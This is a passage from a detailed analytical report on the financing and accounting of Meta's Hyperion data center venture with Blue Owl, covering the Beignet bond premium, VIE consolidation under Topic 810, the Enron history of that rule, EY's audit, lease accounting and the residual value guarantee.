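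Lenders may also have charged extra because privately placed bonds can be hard to resell. But PE Insights reported that Citadel Securities, a market-making firm, was supporting trading in these bonds. According to Longport, they were also the largest investment in a BlackRock high-yield exchange-traded fund, which held $2.1 million of them and whose shares trade daily. The bonds were therefore easier to trade than many private loans, although nobody could be sure of this when Beignet agreed the price.

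Bargaining power probably explains more of the gap. Pimco committed $18 billion and in return demanded a higher yield and guarantees, according to Ren. Without Pimco, Beignet would have had to find other buyers for two-thirds of the largest corporate bond sale in US history, so Pimco could charge for the certainty it provided. The quick rise in the bonds' price is consistent with much of the extra yield being a discount for a very large buyer. IFR wrote that Meta had "paid above its curve", meaning more than the yields on its own bonds would suggest.

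Some of the gap would have remained even if Meta had put the debt on its balance sheet but kept the short leases, the single campus and a lender of Pimco's size, so favorable accounting doesn't explain all of it. The gap can't be divided precisely among these causes.

### Costs the figure leaves out

The $6.5 billion covers only the interest on the bonds and omits the profit of Blue Owl's funds. MTS estimates that Blue Owl's data center funds aim for a return of 10% to 12% a year.

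Such a return on an investment of $2.5 billion to $3 billion would be $250 million to $360 million a year. Meta could have borrowed the same money at 5.44% for about $136 million to $163 million a year, so Blue Owl's equity would cost roughly $115 million to $200 million a year more than Meta's own debt. By comparison, the extra interest on the bonds, at a 1.14-point gap, is about $310 million in the first year of rent. Leaving out Blue Owl's profit therefore omits a substantial part of the cost. Over 20 years of rent, the extra cost of the equity would total about $2 billion to $4 billion before discounting, if Blue Owl's funds kept the same sum invested throughout.

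MTS also reports that the income available for bond payments is about 1.12 times the payments, which gives this estimate some support. It took that ratio from a newsletter's reconstruction of S&P's analysis. With yearly payments of $2.49 billion, about $300 million a year would be left over, or 10% to 12% of Blue Owl's likely investment. Both figures are secondhand, and neither is enough to determine what Blue Owl will earn. Blue Owl might also receive less than it hopes for if Meta leaves, because the guarantee protects only a modest profit.

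Banks' and lawyers' fees are also missing. IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) says that complex deals such as Meta's earn banks much higher fees than ordinary bonds. Morgan Stanley's fee isn't public, but each 0.1% of the bond issue charged in fees would add $27 million.

Beignet added a further cost by borrowing the whole $27.3 billion in October 2025, although the contractors will need the money over several years. It raised almost $30 billion including Blue Owl's equity and initially put $7 billion into the venture, so it would have had about $23 billion left before fees. Meta could instead have borrowed in stages as the bills arrived. If the $23 billion falls steadily to zero by mid-2029 and earns 4% in the meantime, borrowing it early at Meta's own rate of 5.44% would cost about $0.6 billion more than borrowing it when needed. This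 estimate is rough, and Meta might have borrowed early anyway, since its own $30 billion bond sale also raised a large sum at once.

Finally, the deal may have raised the cost of Meta's other borrowing. Ren argues that fund managers regard Beignet as effectively a Meta subsidiary, so those who bought billions of dollars of its bonds sold some of their Meta bonds to limit their exposure to the company. The sales would have pushed up Meta's yields shortly before its $30 billion offering. An increase of 0.1 percentage points on that sum would cost Meta $30 million a year. Meta's bonds did fall in price, but the timing alone doesn't show that the Hyperion deal was the cause. PitchBook attributed the rise in Meta's borrowing costs to doubts about how soon its spending would pay off, and reported that Oracle's thin profits from AI had already made investors more cautious.

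Together, these omissions could easily be larger than the error from ignoring repayments. With a 1.14-point gap, the bonds and Blue Owl's profit would cost Meta about $7 billion to $9 billion more than ordinary debt before discounting, if Meta stays for the full 20 years. The estimate for Blue Owl is much less certain than the bond figure because it depends on a return that neither company has disclosed.

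### Is Meta already paying the premium?

City AM wrote in February 2026 that Meta "is paying" the extra $6.5 billion. At that point Meta had paid none of it as rent, because its leases don't begin until June 2029. Beignet owed the interest. Over the first four months, that interest was only about $100 million more than it would have been at Meta's own borrowing rate, based on a gap of 1.14 percentage points.

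Meta will bear this cost later, since its rent has to repay everything Beignet borrowed, including any money set aside for interest during construction. Once the rent begins, the extra interest shrinks with the debt, from about $310 million in the first year to less than $30 million in the last.

Meta has also not promised to pay all of it. Its first leases end in 2033, when the extra interest will have reached about $2.3 billion. If Meta left then and the sale of the campus repaid the bonds, the extra interest would stop at that amount. It reaches $5.0 billion only if Meta renews its leases four times and stays until 2049. If Meta leaves early, what it owes will depend mainly on the value of the campus and the terms of Meta's guarantee.

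## Why does Meta not have to count the venture as its own?

Meta leaves the venture's assets and debts out of its accounts because it judges that it does not control the venture. Meta builds and manages the campus and will be its only tenant. But it argues that decisions about finding new tenants or buyers affect the venture most, and that it does not make those decisions.

### Control without a majority of votes

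A company normally consolidates another business, adding that business's assets and debts to its own accounts, when it holds more than half of the votes. Blue Owl's side owns 80% of the venture, so this rule alone would not require Meta to consolidate it. But votes are a poor measure of control when contracts have already settled the important decisions, or when someone other than the owners bears the losses. Topic 810, the part of US accounting standards that covers consolidation, has a separate test for such cases, which applies to variable interest entities (VIEs). A variable interest is a stake or contract, such as a guarantee, that gains or loses value along with the entity's assets.

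An entity is a VIE if any of these conditions holds:

- Its owners have put in too little equity for it to operate without further support from someone willing to absorb losses.
- Its owners, as a group, lack the power to direct its main activities, the obligation to absorb its losses or the right to its gains.
- One owner has fewer votes than its share of the gains and losses would suggest, and nearly everything the entity does is for that owner.

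Meta classifies the venture as a VIE but doesn't specify which condition it meets. The guarantee may be enough to make it one, because owners don't count as absorbing losses if someone else protects them. According to an IAS Plus summary, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said that an entity that owns a single data center is typically a VIE. They said any party with a variable interest in one must check whether it is the primary beneficiary, the party that has to consolidate the entity.

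A primary beneficiary has both of the following:

- the power to direct the activities that most significantly affect the entity's economic performance
- an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive gains, that could be significant to the entity

Meta's potential losses are significant, since its guarantee alone covers up to about $28 billion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uh-Oh! Is Meta Platforms Following in Enron’s Footsteps?* (2026) attributes Meta's conclusion to both little power over the venture and limited exposure, but in its filing Meta relies only on the lack of power. With losses this large at stake, Meta would have to consolidate the venture if it had that power. It is also possible that nobody has it. When unrelated parties must agree on every important decision, none of them is the primary beneficiary.

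### How Enron changed the rule

Before 2003, a company could leave a special purpose vehicle out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled the vehicle and had put in equity worth at least 3% of the vehicle's assets. Enron exploited this rule. Bryce recounts that in 1997, Enron wanted to unwind a joint venture called JEDI without adding $600 million of debt to its balance sheet. Its finance chief, Andy Fastow, designed a new entity called Chewco, which was owned by another Enron executive, Michael Kopper.

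Chewco didn't meet even the 3% requirement, because much of its supposed outside equity was borrowed money backed by cash from JEDI. Enron admitted this in November 2001, corrected its accounts back to 1997, and filed for bankruptcy less than a month later.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting rules, introduced the VIE test in January 2003. Whoever bore most of an entity's expected losses had to consolidate it, regardless of voting rights. If nobody did, whoever stood to receive most of the expected gains had to consolidate it. The results depended on forecasts, and banks found ways to keep large investment vehicles off their balance sheets. When those vehicles could no longer borrow in 2007, Citigroup took $49 billion of their assets onto its own books. In 2009, FASB replaced the calculation with the present test of power and significant gains or losses.

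| Period | Who had to consolidate | Likely result for Hyperion |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2003 | The sponsor, unless an independent investor had control and supplied at least 3% | Off Meta's balance sheet, because Blue Owl's funds supplied 8% to 10% of Beignet's money |
| 2003 to 2009 | Whoever bore most of the expected losses | Probably on Meta's balance sheet, because of its guarantee |
| Since 2010 | Whoever has the power and a significant share of gains or losses | Depends on whether Meta has the power |

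FASB wanted the 2009 reform to bring more vehicles onto balance sheets, and for many banks it did. But the reform also lets a company bear most of a vehicle's losses without consolidating it, provided someone else makes the most important decisions. The Straits Times compared Hyperion with the risks that companies moved off their balance sheets before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is partly fair, although the rule that Meta now benefits from was a response to that crisis.

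### Meta's case for remarketing

In the passage of its 2025 annual report that IFR quotes, Meta stated that it lacked power over the activities that matter most, but did not name them. Meta explained its reasoning in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to March. It concluded that decisions about "remarketing the data center campus", including negotiations with future tenants and sales of individual properties, had the greatest effect on the value of the campus or the venture's ability to generate cash. Meta does not direct those decisions, so it is not the primary beneficiary.

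The test concerns the venture's economic performance, and under the contracts most of what Meta does has little effect on that performance, even though Meta is building the campus for its own use. If Meta runs the buildings badly, it still owes the rent. Late construction doesn't appear to delay the rent, and the reported limit on the owners' share of cost overruns would keep that share to about $1.35 billion.

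A sale could have a larger effect. Suppose Meta leaves in 2033 and the campus is worth about $24 billion, roughly what Beignet would still owe. If the seller got 10% more or less than that, the venture's proceeds would change by $2.4 billion.

Topic 810 also contains an example that supports giving weight to an activity that may never happen. A VIE holds a pool of commercial mortgages. One company collects the routine payments, and another takes over any loan that defaults. FASB concludes that the second company has the power, because handling defaults affects the pool's performance most, even though many of the loans will never default. Meta can argue that an empty campus is like a defaulted loan, because the rent is fixed by contract while Meta stays and the venture's results become uncertain only if Meta leaves.

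Meta can also point out that its renewal options run out in 2049, when it must leave or sign a new contract. This adds little to the argument because, at a discount rate of 5.5%, a dollar from a sale in 2049 is worth only about 34 cents in 2029, when the leases begin.

### Problems with the argument

Meta alone decides whether anyone needs to find a new tenant or buyer for the campus before 2049. It can renew its leases every four years, and as long as it does, Blue Owl's side doesn't have to sell or let a campus without a tenant. Meta's renewal decision could therefore matter more to the venture than anything a seller does after Meta leaves.

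The Wall Street Journal made a broader objection in February 2026, in a report that Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting* reproduces in part. It called Meta's claim to lack power over the venture "debatable", because Meta knows how to run AI data centers and Blue Owl is a financier. The Journal argued that Meta's decisions and know-how will determine whether the venture succeeds. The Journal partly confuses Meta's AI business with the venture, which collects the same rent whether or not Meta makes good use of the buildings. But the AI business does affect the venture at each lease renewal, since Meta is more likely to stay if that business is doing well.

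If Meta can dismiss construction as a minor influence on the venture because it covers most overruns, then remarketing should also matter less, because Meta's guarantee covers much of a fall in the campus's value. But Meta's payment under the guarantee would depend on the property's fair value, according to its filing, and not on the price a seller obtains. The venture could therefore still suffer from a poor sale or keep a gain from a good one, though the guarantee narrows the range of outcomes that make remarketing important.

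Another of FASB's examples is closer to Hyperion. A VIE borrows $950, raises $50 of equity and buys a property for a single highly rated tenant on a five-year lease. The tenant operates the property and guarantees part of its value. When the lease ends, the tenant must either buy the property for a fixed price or find a buyer on the VIE's behalf. FASB concludes that the tenant must consolidate the VIE.

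Like the structure in FASB's example, Hyperion has a highly rated tenant, a short first lease, a thin layer of equity and a guarantee. The main differences are that Meta discloses no option to buy the campus at a fixed price and says it does not direct the remarketing. These differences matter because they give other people both the job of selling the campus and most of any gain, but they are small changes to an otherwise similar structure.

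Under Topic 810, a company whose share of the losses far exceeds its stated power must also consider whether it has more power than the contracts suggest. This provision counts against Meta, which owns 20% of the venture but has guaranteed much of the campus's value. The provision is not decisive, however, and a large guarantee does not by itself give Meta a say in who buys the campus.

Hudson Labs' *Oracle Has $260B of Data Center Leases Off Its Balance Sheet* quotes a filing by Equinix, a data center operator with its own joint ventures. The filing lists construction, operations, marketing, financing and property sales as the key activities of Equinix's VIEs. Meta chose only remarketing, which looks narrow by comparison. But Equinix's ventures may have different leases, and operations matter more to a landlord whose income depends on keeping customers.

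### How likely does a departure have to be?

Meta's argument is weaker the less likely Meta is to leave. Topic 810 sets no minimum probability, but remarketing could hardly be the most important activity if Meta were almost certain to stay until 2049.

Meta's plan to expand the site and the expense of moving thousands of servers suggest that it will stay for a long time. But Meta's filing describes the venture as a source of "strategic optionality and flexibility", and the clearest example is the right to leave every four years. Meta probably wouldn't pay extra for that right if it never expected to use it.

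Remarketing can matter most even if Meta is right that it probably won't have to pay under the guarantee. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Meta leaves in 2033 and, if it does, an even chance that the campus is worth less than the guaranteed amount. The chance of a payment is then only 20%, but the chance that the campus needs a new tenant or buyer is 40%.

Meta's accounting will face a stronger test in 2029, when the leases begin and Meta must decide whether it is reasonably certain to renew them. If it is, its current argument that remarketing matters most will be harder to defend. Meta must also reassess whether it is the primary beneficiary as circumstances change, so its current conclusion may not last until the bonds mature.

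On the public evidence, Meta's position is defensible but not clearly right. It is strongest if Blue Owl's side can choose tenants and buyers without Meta's consent. It would be much weaker if Meta had a right to buy the campus cheaply or could block a sale to a competitor. The contracts that would settle these points are private.

### What EY approved

EY, Meta's auditor, has read those contracts. It gave an unqualified opinion on Meta's 2025 accounts, meaning it found them fairly presented, in all material respects, under US accounting rules. EY couldn't have dismissed Hyperion as too small to matter, since the $27.3 billion of bonds equals about 7% of the total assets Meta reported. Its opinion is therefore good evidence that the accounting is allowed. The opinion does not mean that Hyperion is a sound investment, that the balance sheet gives a full picture of Meta's risks, or that every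 auditor would have agreed.

EY also made Meta's decision not to count the venture as its own a critical audit matter. It called auditing the decision "especially challenging" because it takes judgment to identify the venture's most important activities and decide whether Meta directs them. Critics dispute Meta's choice of remarketing as one of those activities.

Auditors rarely single out a specific, high-profile transaction at a major client in this way, according to Slashdot's extract from the Journal. An auditor can find a question difficult and still be confident of the answer, so a critical audit matter isn't necessarily a sign of a "borderline call", as IFR took this one to be. InvestSkill's *META 10-K Deep Dive* notes that the same audit report had two other critical audit matters, on legal losses and uncertain tax positions. Neither means that EY thought Meta's figures were nearly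 wrong.

IFR also raised the possibility that an important client could influence its auditors. This is a general weakness of a system in which companies pay their own auditors, but IFR offered no evidence that Meta had pressured EY. Its more practical point was that a different auditor might reach a different conclusion about a similar deal.

EY's opinion covers Meta's annual accounts. Meta explained remarketing more fully in a later quarterly report, which EY did not audit, but EY had already examined the underlying decision for the annual report.

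### Would consolidation add the bonds to Meta's debt?

Beignet, rather than the venture, owes the $27.3 billion of bonds, so they would not automatically appear on Meta's balance sheet if Meta had to consolidate the venture. IFR reads Meta's statement about power as referring to Beignet, but Meta's note refers to the venture.

Approximate figures for October 2025 show the difference. Meta's annual report, as quoted by InvestSkill, values the property Meta contributed at $4.30 billion after liabilities, which matches the estimate from the cash payments. Including the cash left after the payment to Meta, the venture held about $8.8 billion. The table ignores fees and assumes that Blue Owl's funds put $2.5 billion into Beignet.

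| Amounts on Meta's balance sheet | Meta consolidates neither | Meta consolidates the venture | Meta consolidates the venture and Beignet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's stake | $1.8 billion | $0 | $0 |
| The venture's property and cash | $0 | $8.8 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Beignet's unspent cash | $0 | $0 | $22.8 billion |
| **Total assets from the deal** | **$1.8 billion** | **$8.8 billion** | **$31.6 billion** |
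| Bonds | $0 | $0 | $27.3 billion |
| Outside owners' share | $0 | $7.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Meta's share | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |

In the middle case, Beignet's stake would normally appear in equity as a "noncontrolling interest". Meta would show more assets but no more debt, which could make it look less indebted. The accounting might differ if the contracts could force Meta to buy the stake.

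Meta would then have to apply the VIE test to Beignet as well. Beignet's only major long-term asset is its share of the venture, so power over the venture could largely establish power over Beignet. Meta's guarantee also indirectly protects Beignet's lenders. Meta could therefore plausibly have to consolidate both companies, but that would require a second decision, about whether it controls Beignet.

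### How far does the Enron comparison go?

The Journal had criticized the accounting before EY's report appeared. According to Longport's summary, *"Implicit Guarantee" but "Not Consolidated"!*, the Journal's November 2025 article described Meta as wanting both outside money for a giant data center and a way to keep the resulting debt and assets off its balance sheet, two goals that seemed impossible to reconcile.

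Like Meta, Enron used a separate entity, Chewco, to avoid reporting more debt while keeping much of the risk that the debt created. One former Enron executive told Bryce that the Hyperion deal "reminds me of some Enron deals".

But Chewco broke the rules of its time, and even Enron's board was not fully informed about its structure or Kopper's ownership. Meta has disclosed its arrangement, and its main partner is an outside investment firm whose funds put in billions of dollars.

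The outside ownership is less reassuring than the disclosure. Unlike Kopper at Enron, Blue Owl's funds are independent of Meta, but they may have less to lose than an ordinary owner because Meta's guarantee reportedly protects their investment too.

A better reason for concern is that this accounting could hide weakness at another company. In a Bloomberg Law article excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *Big Tech AI Spree Revives Accounting Devices That Toppled Enron* (2026), accounting consultant Tom Selling asked what would happen if a company using it turned out to be "a house of cards". Meta does not fit that description, since it earned almost as much in the first quarter of 2026 as Beignet borrowed. The accounting would be more dangerous at a company that needed the borrowed money to survive, especially if investors relied on the balance sheet alone.

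National Law Review's *AI Data Center Construction* (2026) argues that AI data center projects do not necessarily raise new accounting questions, but make existing ones about consolidation and leases more important because so much money is involved. That is fair as a description of the rules, but a judgment that investors could ignore at a small subsidiary deserves more attention when it determines how Meta accounts for a $27 billion project.

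### What regulators have done

Regulators have asked for information and clearer disclosure, but the SEC does not appear to have taken public action against Meta over Hyperion. FASB has not changed the VIE test in response to such deals, and Congress does not appear to have passed a law about them. The SEC could still be making a private inquiry, since it often reviews companies' filings before publishing any correspondence.

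In May 2026, Sheri York, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said the agency's staff were getting many questions about data center financing. She stressed that the facts of each deal matter and that investors benefit when they can see how its parts fit together (Iacone, 2026, *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing*). She did not accuse Meta of getting its accounting wrong.

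The SEC's staff also issued a letter in July agreeing that certain bonds backed by data centers fall outside the rules for asset-backed securities, according to Alston & Bird's *SEC Releases Guidance on Data Center Securitizations* (2026). One of those rules requires sponsors, the firms behind a deal, to keep some of its risk. Lawyers told Stan (*Data centre securitisation*, 2026) that sponsors could now hold less equity, although the letter has no legal force. The letter concerns how companies can sell such bonds and does not change who must consolidate a VIE.

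In January 2026, Elizabeth Warren and three other senators criticized Hyperion in a letter to Bessent as chair of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators that watches for threats to the financial system. The letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, asked the council to use the Treasury's research office to compel lenders to provide data. The senators did not ask the SEC or FASB to review Meta's accounts. They wanted confirmation of a formal investigation by February 13, but no public announcement of one appears to have followed.

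FASB could change the test. Its investor advisers discussed consolidation in November 2025, according to Deloitte's *FASB Releases IAC Meeting Recap* (2026), and returned to data center financing the following May. Between those discussions, FASB's chair, Rich Jones, added data center investments and private credit to the board's research agenda. CFO Dive described the project as an effort to monitor accounting trends and identify possible improvements. The staff's findings will help the board decide whether to begin work on new rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Accounting Board Researches Private Credit, Data Investments* (2026).

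In October 2026, FASB proposed changes to the equity method, which Meta uses to report its 20% stake as a single item on its balance sheet. Bramwell (2026), in *FASB Focuses on Equity Method Investments in Latest Proposal*, described the changes as "targeted improvements". They concern how a company accounts for a stake in a business it does not consolidate, so they would not determine whether Meta controls the venture.

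## What has Meta promised to pay, and how much of it is recorded?

Meta says it could lose $45.99 billion on the venture, but only $2.37 billion of that, its stake, was on its balance sheet at the end of March 2026. Meta recorded no liability for the rent it has promised or for its guarantee. It will record the first four years of rent when the leases begin in 2029, at about $10.8 billion if it discounts the rent at 5.5%. It may never record a liability for the guarantee, which could cost it up to about $28 billion.

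This treatment follows from Meta's decision not to consolidate the venture. If Meta did consolidate it, the leases and the guarantee would be arrangements within one group, so they would drop out of the group's accounts and the campus would appear there instead.

### Four years of rent or twenty

Meta has committed itself to about $12.31 billion of rent for the first four-year terms, or $3.08 billion a year, but has not disclosed the rent for later terms. If the rent stayed flat, 20 years would cost:

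12.31 ÷ 4 × 20 ≈ $62 billion

Meta has firmly promised only a fifth of that, because it can stop renting in 2033, 2037, 2041 or 2045. Later rents may differ from the first, but they probably can't be much lower, because Beignet needs about $2.5 billion a year for its bonds if it repays them in equal installments.

Meta has made longer commitments at other data centers. In July 2026, it signed about $68 billion of leases with terms of 18 to 20 years, according to the technology news site BTW Media. A tenant that commits to 20 years owes rent for the whole period, even if it no longer wants the buildings. At Hyperion, Meta can also have 20 years of use, but it commits to only four years at a time.

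### What Meta will record in 2029

Topic 842, the part of US accounting standards that covers leases, requires tenants to put almost every lease longer than a year on their balance sheets. When the landlord makes the property available, the tenant records the present value of the future rent as a liability, along with an asset of about the same size.

The standard divides leases into finance leases, which resemble buying the property on credit, and operating leases, which resemble ordinary renting. Before Topic 842 took effect for public companies in 2019, tenants could leave operating leases off their balance sheets for the entire term, but now they must record both kinds.

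An exception applies to a tenant that controls a building during construction, for example because it can take over the unfinished structure at any time. Meta is managing Hyperion's construction but has not recorded the unfinished buildings as its own, so it presumably concluded that the venture controls the site.

In 2029, Meta will count the four years of rent it cannot avoid, plus the rent for any renewal it is reasonably certain to choose. The table assumes flat rent, one payment at the end of each year, and a discount rate of 5.5%, close to Meta's long-term borrowing rate in 2025.

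| Years Meta counts | Total rent | Liability when the leases begin |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $12.3 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 8 | $24.6 billion | $19.5 billion |
| 12 | $36.9 billion | $26.5 billion |
| 20 | $61.6 billion | $36.8 billion |

Meta's judgment about renewals could therefore more than triple the liability. The 20-year figure exceeds the original bond issue because the rent must also provide a profit for Blue Owl's funds and because the bonds' 6.58% coupon is above the 5.5% discount rate.

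To decide whether a renewal is reasonably certain, a tenant must consider its economic reasons for staying, including the expense of moving, the value of any improvements it has made, the importance of the property to its business and the cost of leaving. Most of these favor a long stay at Hyperion, especially since Meta could struggle to find another site with 2 gigawatts of power. The guarantee adds to the cost of leaving, at least when the campus has lost value.

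Meta can respond that nobody in 2029 can predict its computing needs in 2033. MBI Deep Dives similarly explained the short leases by arguing that Meta is probably confident that demand for computing will grow but less certain which kind of data center will suit it in five or ten years. Owning Hyperion would tie Meta to the layout, power supply and cooling it chose in 2025.

A tenant reassesses its lease term when it exercises an option or after a significant event within its control, such as a major investment in the building. A fall in data center rents alone would not require Meta to reassess.

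If Meta counts only its current four-year term, its recorded liability will shrink much faster than the debt that its rent is paying off:

| Middle of | Rent liability on Meta's balance sheet | Beignet's debt |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $10.8 billion | $27.3 billion |
| 2030 | $8.3 billion | $26.6 billion |
| 2031 | $5.7 billion | $25.9 billion |
| 2032 | $2.9 billion | $25.1 billion |
| 2033, if Meta leaves | $0 | $24.2 billion |
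| 2033, if Meta renews | $10.8 billion | $24.2 billion |

The liability would then fall and jump back up every four years. The jump would probably come some time before a term ended, when Meta had to tell the venture its decision. Even so, Meta's balance sheet in mid-2032 could show less than $3 billion for a campus on which Beignet owed $25 billion.

### How the guarantee works

Meta may have to make a payment under its residual value guarantee (RVG) if it terminates a lease or decides not to renew one. According to Meta, "certain other conditions" must be met as well, but it has not published them. For each property, the most it would then owe is:

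payment = max(0, RVG threshold − fair value)

The RVG threshold is the amount Meta has guaranteed for that property, and fair value is the price the property would fetch in an orderly sale at that time. Meta owes nothing if the property is worth more than the threshold.

The thresholds add up to about $28 billion and fall over time. In its announcement, Meta described the payment as "capped" but gave no amount. A week later, MBI Deep Dives guessed that the cap was 80% to 90% of the campus's cost, or about $23 billion at the midpoint. The thresholds Meta has since disclosed add up to more than that, and Meta's description of the formula includes no other cap.

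Meta's $28 billion guarantee threshold is 103% of Beignet's bond issue. For its El Paso venture, Meta announced a guarantee of about $13 billion, which is 104% of the accompanying $12.5 billion of debt. The similarity suggests that Meta and its partners based the size of each guarantee on the amount of debt it had to protect.

The guarantee could also protect Blue Owl's investment and a modest profit, as the Journal reported, if the threshold falls more slowly than the debt. In mid-2033, when Meta can first decline to renew, Beignet would owe about $24.2 billion. Blue Owl's equity of $2.5 billion to $3 billion brings the total to roughly $27 billion, so a threshold still close to $28 billion then would cover both and leave a small profit.

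Because Meta guaranteed each property separately, it could owe money even if the campus as a whole had kept its value. Suppose Meta left two buildings with thresholds of $3 billion each, and one was worth $4 billion and the other $1 billion. Meta would owe $2 billion for the second building, because the surplus on the first would not reduce the shortfall, even though the buildings' combined value would be only $1 billion below the combined threshold.

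Meta's announcement referred to the value "of the campus", which could mean a single calculation for the whole site. The later filing is more specific, so it is more likely to reflect the contract. Neither document explains whether Meta may keep some buildings and give up others. A vacated building might be hard to rent out if it shared power and network equipment with the buildings Meta kept.

### Leaving after eight years

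Suppose Meta renews every lease once and then leaves in mid-2037. With equal yearly payments, Beignet would still owe $20.3 billion. Meta has not published its threshold for that year, so this example uses an invented one of $22 billion.

| | Campus has kept most of its value | Campus has lost most of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Fair value | $25 billion | $12 billion |
| RVG threshold (invented) | $22 billion | $22 billion |
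| **Meta's payment** | **$0** | **$10 billion** |
| Fair value plus payment | $25 billion | $22 billion |
| Beignet's debt | $20.3 billion | $20.3 billion |
| Left over after the debt | $4.7 billion | $1.7 billion |

In the second case, Meta would have paid $24.6 billion in rent and $10 billion under the guarantee. That comes to $4.3 billion for each year it used the campus, instead of $3.1 billion.

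The lenders are repaid in full in both cases, but only if two assumptions hold. The first is that a buyer pays the estimated fair value. If an appraiser valued the campus at $12 billion and the best offer was $10 billion, the venture would have only $20 billion, slightly less than the debt. Who appraises the campus and how could therefore matter a great deal, especially since few campuses this large are ever sold.

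The second assumption is that Beignet receives enough of the money. Meta's payment goes to the venture, of which Beignet owns 80%. If the venture divided $22 billion between its owners in proportion to their stakes, Beignet would get $17.6 billion, $2.7 billion less than its debt, and Meta would recover $4.4 billion as the other owner. The threshold would have to be about $25.4 billion for an 80-20 split to protect the lenders. The Journal's account says the bonds are repaid first, which suggests that the contracts give Beignet's lenders priority over the owners.

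### Does the guarantee cover the last exit?

Meta's guarantee applies to "the first 16 years of operations", according to its announcement. Meta can stay for 20 years, and its last chance to leave early comes at the end of year 16. The wording does not make clear whether the guarantee would cover a departure on that date.

Beignet would still owe about $8.5 billion in mid-2045, after 16 equal payments. If the guarantee had just expired, the lenders would have to rely on the sale of a 16-year-old campus for repayment.

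The announcement describes a payment if certain conditions are met "following a non-renewal or termination of a lease". If the timing depends on Meta's decision not to renew, the guarantee would apply, because Meta would make that decision before the end of year 16. But if one of the conditions can only be met after Meta moves out, that might happen after year 16, when the guarantee would no longer apply. Meta's wording for El Paso is more specific and slightly favors the second reading, since it refers to conditions being met "within the first 16 years of the lease term". However, El Paso has a different contract, which may not match Hyperion's.

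The economics suggest that the guarantee covers an exit in 2045, at year 16. If Meta renews then, it commits to four more years of rent, about $12.3 billion in total. That would exceed Beignet's last four bond payments, which would total about $10 billion, so the lenders would no longer need a guarantee. They would need one that day if Meta didn't renew. A 16-year guarantee followed by a four-year lease therefore protects the bonds for their full term, provided the guarantee includes the year-16 exit. Lenders who had negotiated protection for the first three exits are unlikely to have overlooked the fourth.

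The guarantee doesn't cover Meta's final departure in 2049. The bonds should be repaid by then, and the venture's owners will bear any fall in the campus's value.

### Why Meta records nothing for the guarantee

Meta says payments under the guarantee "are not probable, and therefore no liability has been recorded to date". In US accounting, "probable" means likely to happen, which accountants commonly take to mean a chance of at least about 70%.

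Companies that guarantee someone else's debt must usually record the guarantee at fair value from the start, even if they don't expect to pay. A tenant's guarantee of the value of the property it leases is generally exempt. Under Topic 842, the tenant adds to its lease liability only the amount it will probably owe on the guarantee.

The recorded amount can therefore be very different from the expected cost. If Meta had a 20% chance of owing $10 billion, the expected cost would be $2 billion, but Meta would record nothing. If the chance rose to 80%, it would have to record about $10 billion, less any discount for the delay before payment.

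The same standard applies to Meta's legal disputes. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay a $25 billion penalty in a privacy case. Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* that Meta plans to appeal but has already recorded a liability of undisclosed size. A loss is much easier to call probable when a court has ordered it than when it depends on a possible fall in property values after 2033.

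For now, Meta's judgment about the guarantee is reasonable. Meta would have to pay only if it abandoned a campus it has not yet occupied and the property was then worth less than the threshold. The judgment would be harder in a slump. Moody's described a gap in which a tenant records neither the renewal rent nor the guarantee, and in a slump that gap could be large.

Suppose that in mid-2032 the campus is worth $14 billion, the threshold for the following year is $26 billion, and Meta thinks there is a 60% chance that it will renew. It will owe another $12.3 billion of rent if it renews, or $12 billion under the guarantee if it doesn't. Neither outcome is likely enough for Meta to record. Its balance sheet therefore shows only the rent for the last year of the current lease, about $2.9 billion, although Meta will owe roughly $12 billion more whatever it decides.

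An auditor could object that if Meta measures its lease as if it will leave in 2033, it should arguably judge the guarantee on the same basis, which would make a payment probable. Topic 842 explicitly requires this consistency for penalties that a tenant pays to end a lease early. For residual value guarantees, the only test is whether the tenant will probably owe the money.

### Operating lease or finance lease?

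Meta describes the Hyperion leases as operating leases. Under Topic 842, a lease is a finance lease if any of these conditions holds:

- The tenant will own the property when the lease ends.
- The tenant has an option to buy it and is reasonably certain to do so.
- The lease lasts for most of the property's remaining useful life, which companies usually take to mean at least 75%.
- The present value of the rent, plus any residual value the tenant has guaranteed, is substantially all of the property's fair value, usually taken to mean at least 90%.
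- The property is so specialized that the landlord is not expected to have another use for it afterwards.

Meta discloses no transfer of ownership or option to buy. MBI Deep Dives puts a data center's life at 20 to 30 years, so a four-year lease is well short of three-quarters of it. On the last condition, Meta's position that someone else could use the campus is consistent with its argument about consolidation, which treats finding a new tenant as the venture's most important activity.

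The fourth condition is the difficult one because a tenant must count the full amount of its guarantee, even if it will probably never pay. The guarantee can therefore add many billions of dollars to the amount used to classify the lease without adding anything to the lease liability.

Suppose the threshold in mid-2033 equals Beignet's remaining debt of $24.2 billion. Discounted at 5.5% to the start of the leases, the sum is:

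10.8 + 24.2 ÷ 1.055⁴ ≈ $30.3 billion

If the campus were worth only its $27 billion development cost, this would be 112% of its value, above the usual 90% limit. On those assumptions, Hyperion's leases would be finance leases.

The ratio could fall below 90% in two ways. The first is for the campus to be worth more than $33.7 billion when the leases begin, a quarter more than the development cost. That is plausible, because a finished data center with a power supply should be worth more than it cost to build, and the cost figure appears to leave out interest during construction. If the threshold in 2033 were still $28 billion, the campus would have to be worth more than $37 billion.

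The second is a much lower threshold. With a campus worth $27 billion, it would have to fall below about $16.7 billion by 2033. That would leave about $7.5 billion of the bonds unprotected at Meta's first exit, which is hard to reconcile with their A+ rating.

A high valuation is therefore the likelier explanation. Other details, such as the unpublished conditions on the guarantee, could also matter, as could differences between properties, because Meta must test each lease separately. Meta does not show the calculation in its announcement or in the note on the venture in its March accounts.

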